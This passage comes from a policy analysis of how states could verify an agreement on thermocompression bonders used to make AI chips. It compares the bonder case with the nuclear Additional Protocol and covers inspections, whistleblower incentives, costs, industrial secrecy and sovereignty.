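- **Scale instead of serial numbers.** The state describes how much a site makes but does not have to list each machine.
- **Slow updates.** Declarations for one calendar year are due by May 15 of the next. A workshop that opened in January 2027 might not appear until May 2028.
- **Exports only.** States report each export of specified equipment every quarter, with its quantity and destination. They file no such report for a machine delivered within the country, which is the case that matters most for a Chinese bonder.
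- **Selective checks.** The protocol tells inspectors not to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit a declared manufacturer to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and examine its production and shipping records. A state that cannot provide access has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

Nuclear inspectors can also request access to places that the state has not declared, but mainly to take environmental samples. Particles of uranium can reveal past enrichment. Copper and silicon dust would not reveal a bonder, because both are normal in any packaging plant. An agreement on bonders would have to let inspectors look around an undeclared site and open its machines, as well as take samples.

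The protocol is also much looser for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States, which choose the measures they accept. In the version the UK government (2024) published, for example, Britain declares the listed manufacturing only where that manufacturing is linked to nuclear fuel work in a state without nuclear weapons. The two countries that matter most for AI chips would therefore have to accept more intrusive rules on bonders than the protocol requires of them on centrifuges.

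Baker finds no known major failures where the Additional Protocol supplements ordinary nuclear inspections. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted serious violations under it, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

### Short notice and protected whistleblowers

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another part of a site they are already inspecting. A day might be enough to remove a bonder, but it would be harder to remove the cleaning, thinning and inspection tools around it, explain the unused power and gas connections, and return everything to working order afterwards. Two hours' notice would work far better than a day's at a declared packaging plant, where inspectors would be looking for extra machines in an adjoining room.

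Inspectors still need a reason to visit an undeclared site, and it will often come from a person. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that someone who wants to report a violation doesn't have to seek out a foreign official. They also warn that whether these measures work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

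If protecting and rewarding whistleblowers raised each person's annual chance of telling an outsider from the 0.1% assumed earlier to 1%, the annual chance of a leak from a secret program of 100 people would rise from 10% to 63%. But perhaps only 20 people would need to know that five machines had been diverted, and the chance of a leak would then be 18%. Whistleblowers may well be enough to expose a covert supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, but they are much less reliable against a small diversion. A register is most useful against small diversions because it can expose a missing machine even if everyone involved stays silent.

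### Cost, industrial secrets and sovereignty

The register would be cheap to run. Only a few hundred TC bonders were sold worldwide in 2024, so a small office could record every sale. Permanent teams at toolmakers and checks on dies at memory factories would cost more. Baker estimates that the direct costs of inspecting large AI data centres would be similar to or lower than the costs states accept for nuclear inspections. Including bonders would add relatively few sites, although stopping a memory line for even an hour could be expensive for its owner.

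Industrial secrecy is a stronger objection. Inspectors inside a packaging plant might see temperatures, pressures and yields that competitors would pay for, and a list of bonder deliveries would reveal each memory maker's expansion plans. Micron and SK hynix would object as much as CXMT. The Additional Protocol handles this through managed access, which lets a state protect commercial information as long as inspectors can still do their work. A factory could cover its control screens and show only the serial plate, the bond head and the number of dies processed.

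Managed access does not address the fear of sanctions that discourages Chinese toolmakers from naming their customers. The toolmakers would probably cooperate only if the agreement kept the register confidential and barred governments from using it for export controls. A government might break that promise, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, information that was arguably more dangerous to reveal.

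Sovereignty may be the hardest problem. Beijing has spent heavily on domestic tools to escape foreign control, and under an agreement it would have to let foreigners count them. The main reply is that American, Dutch and South Korean firms would accept the same inspections, and that China would gain equal access to their records. Whether this is enough depends on how much both governments fear uncontrolled AI. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze sovereignty or commercial interests, but warn that these may become obstacles before technical limits do.

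Governments could begin by confidentially exchanging serial numbers for new bonders, without inspections. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. If inspections of bonders began years later, inspectors could check the machines against a list drawn up before either side knew which ones it might want to hide.
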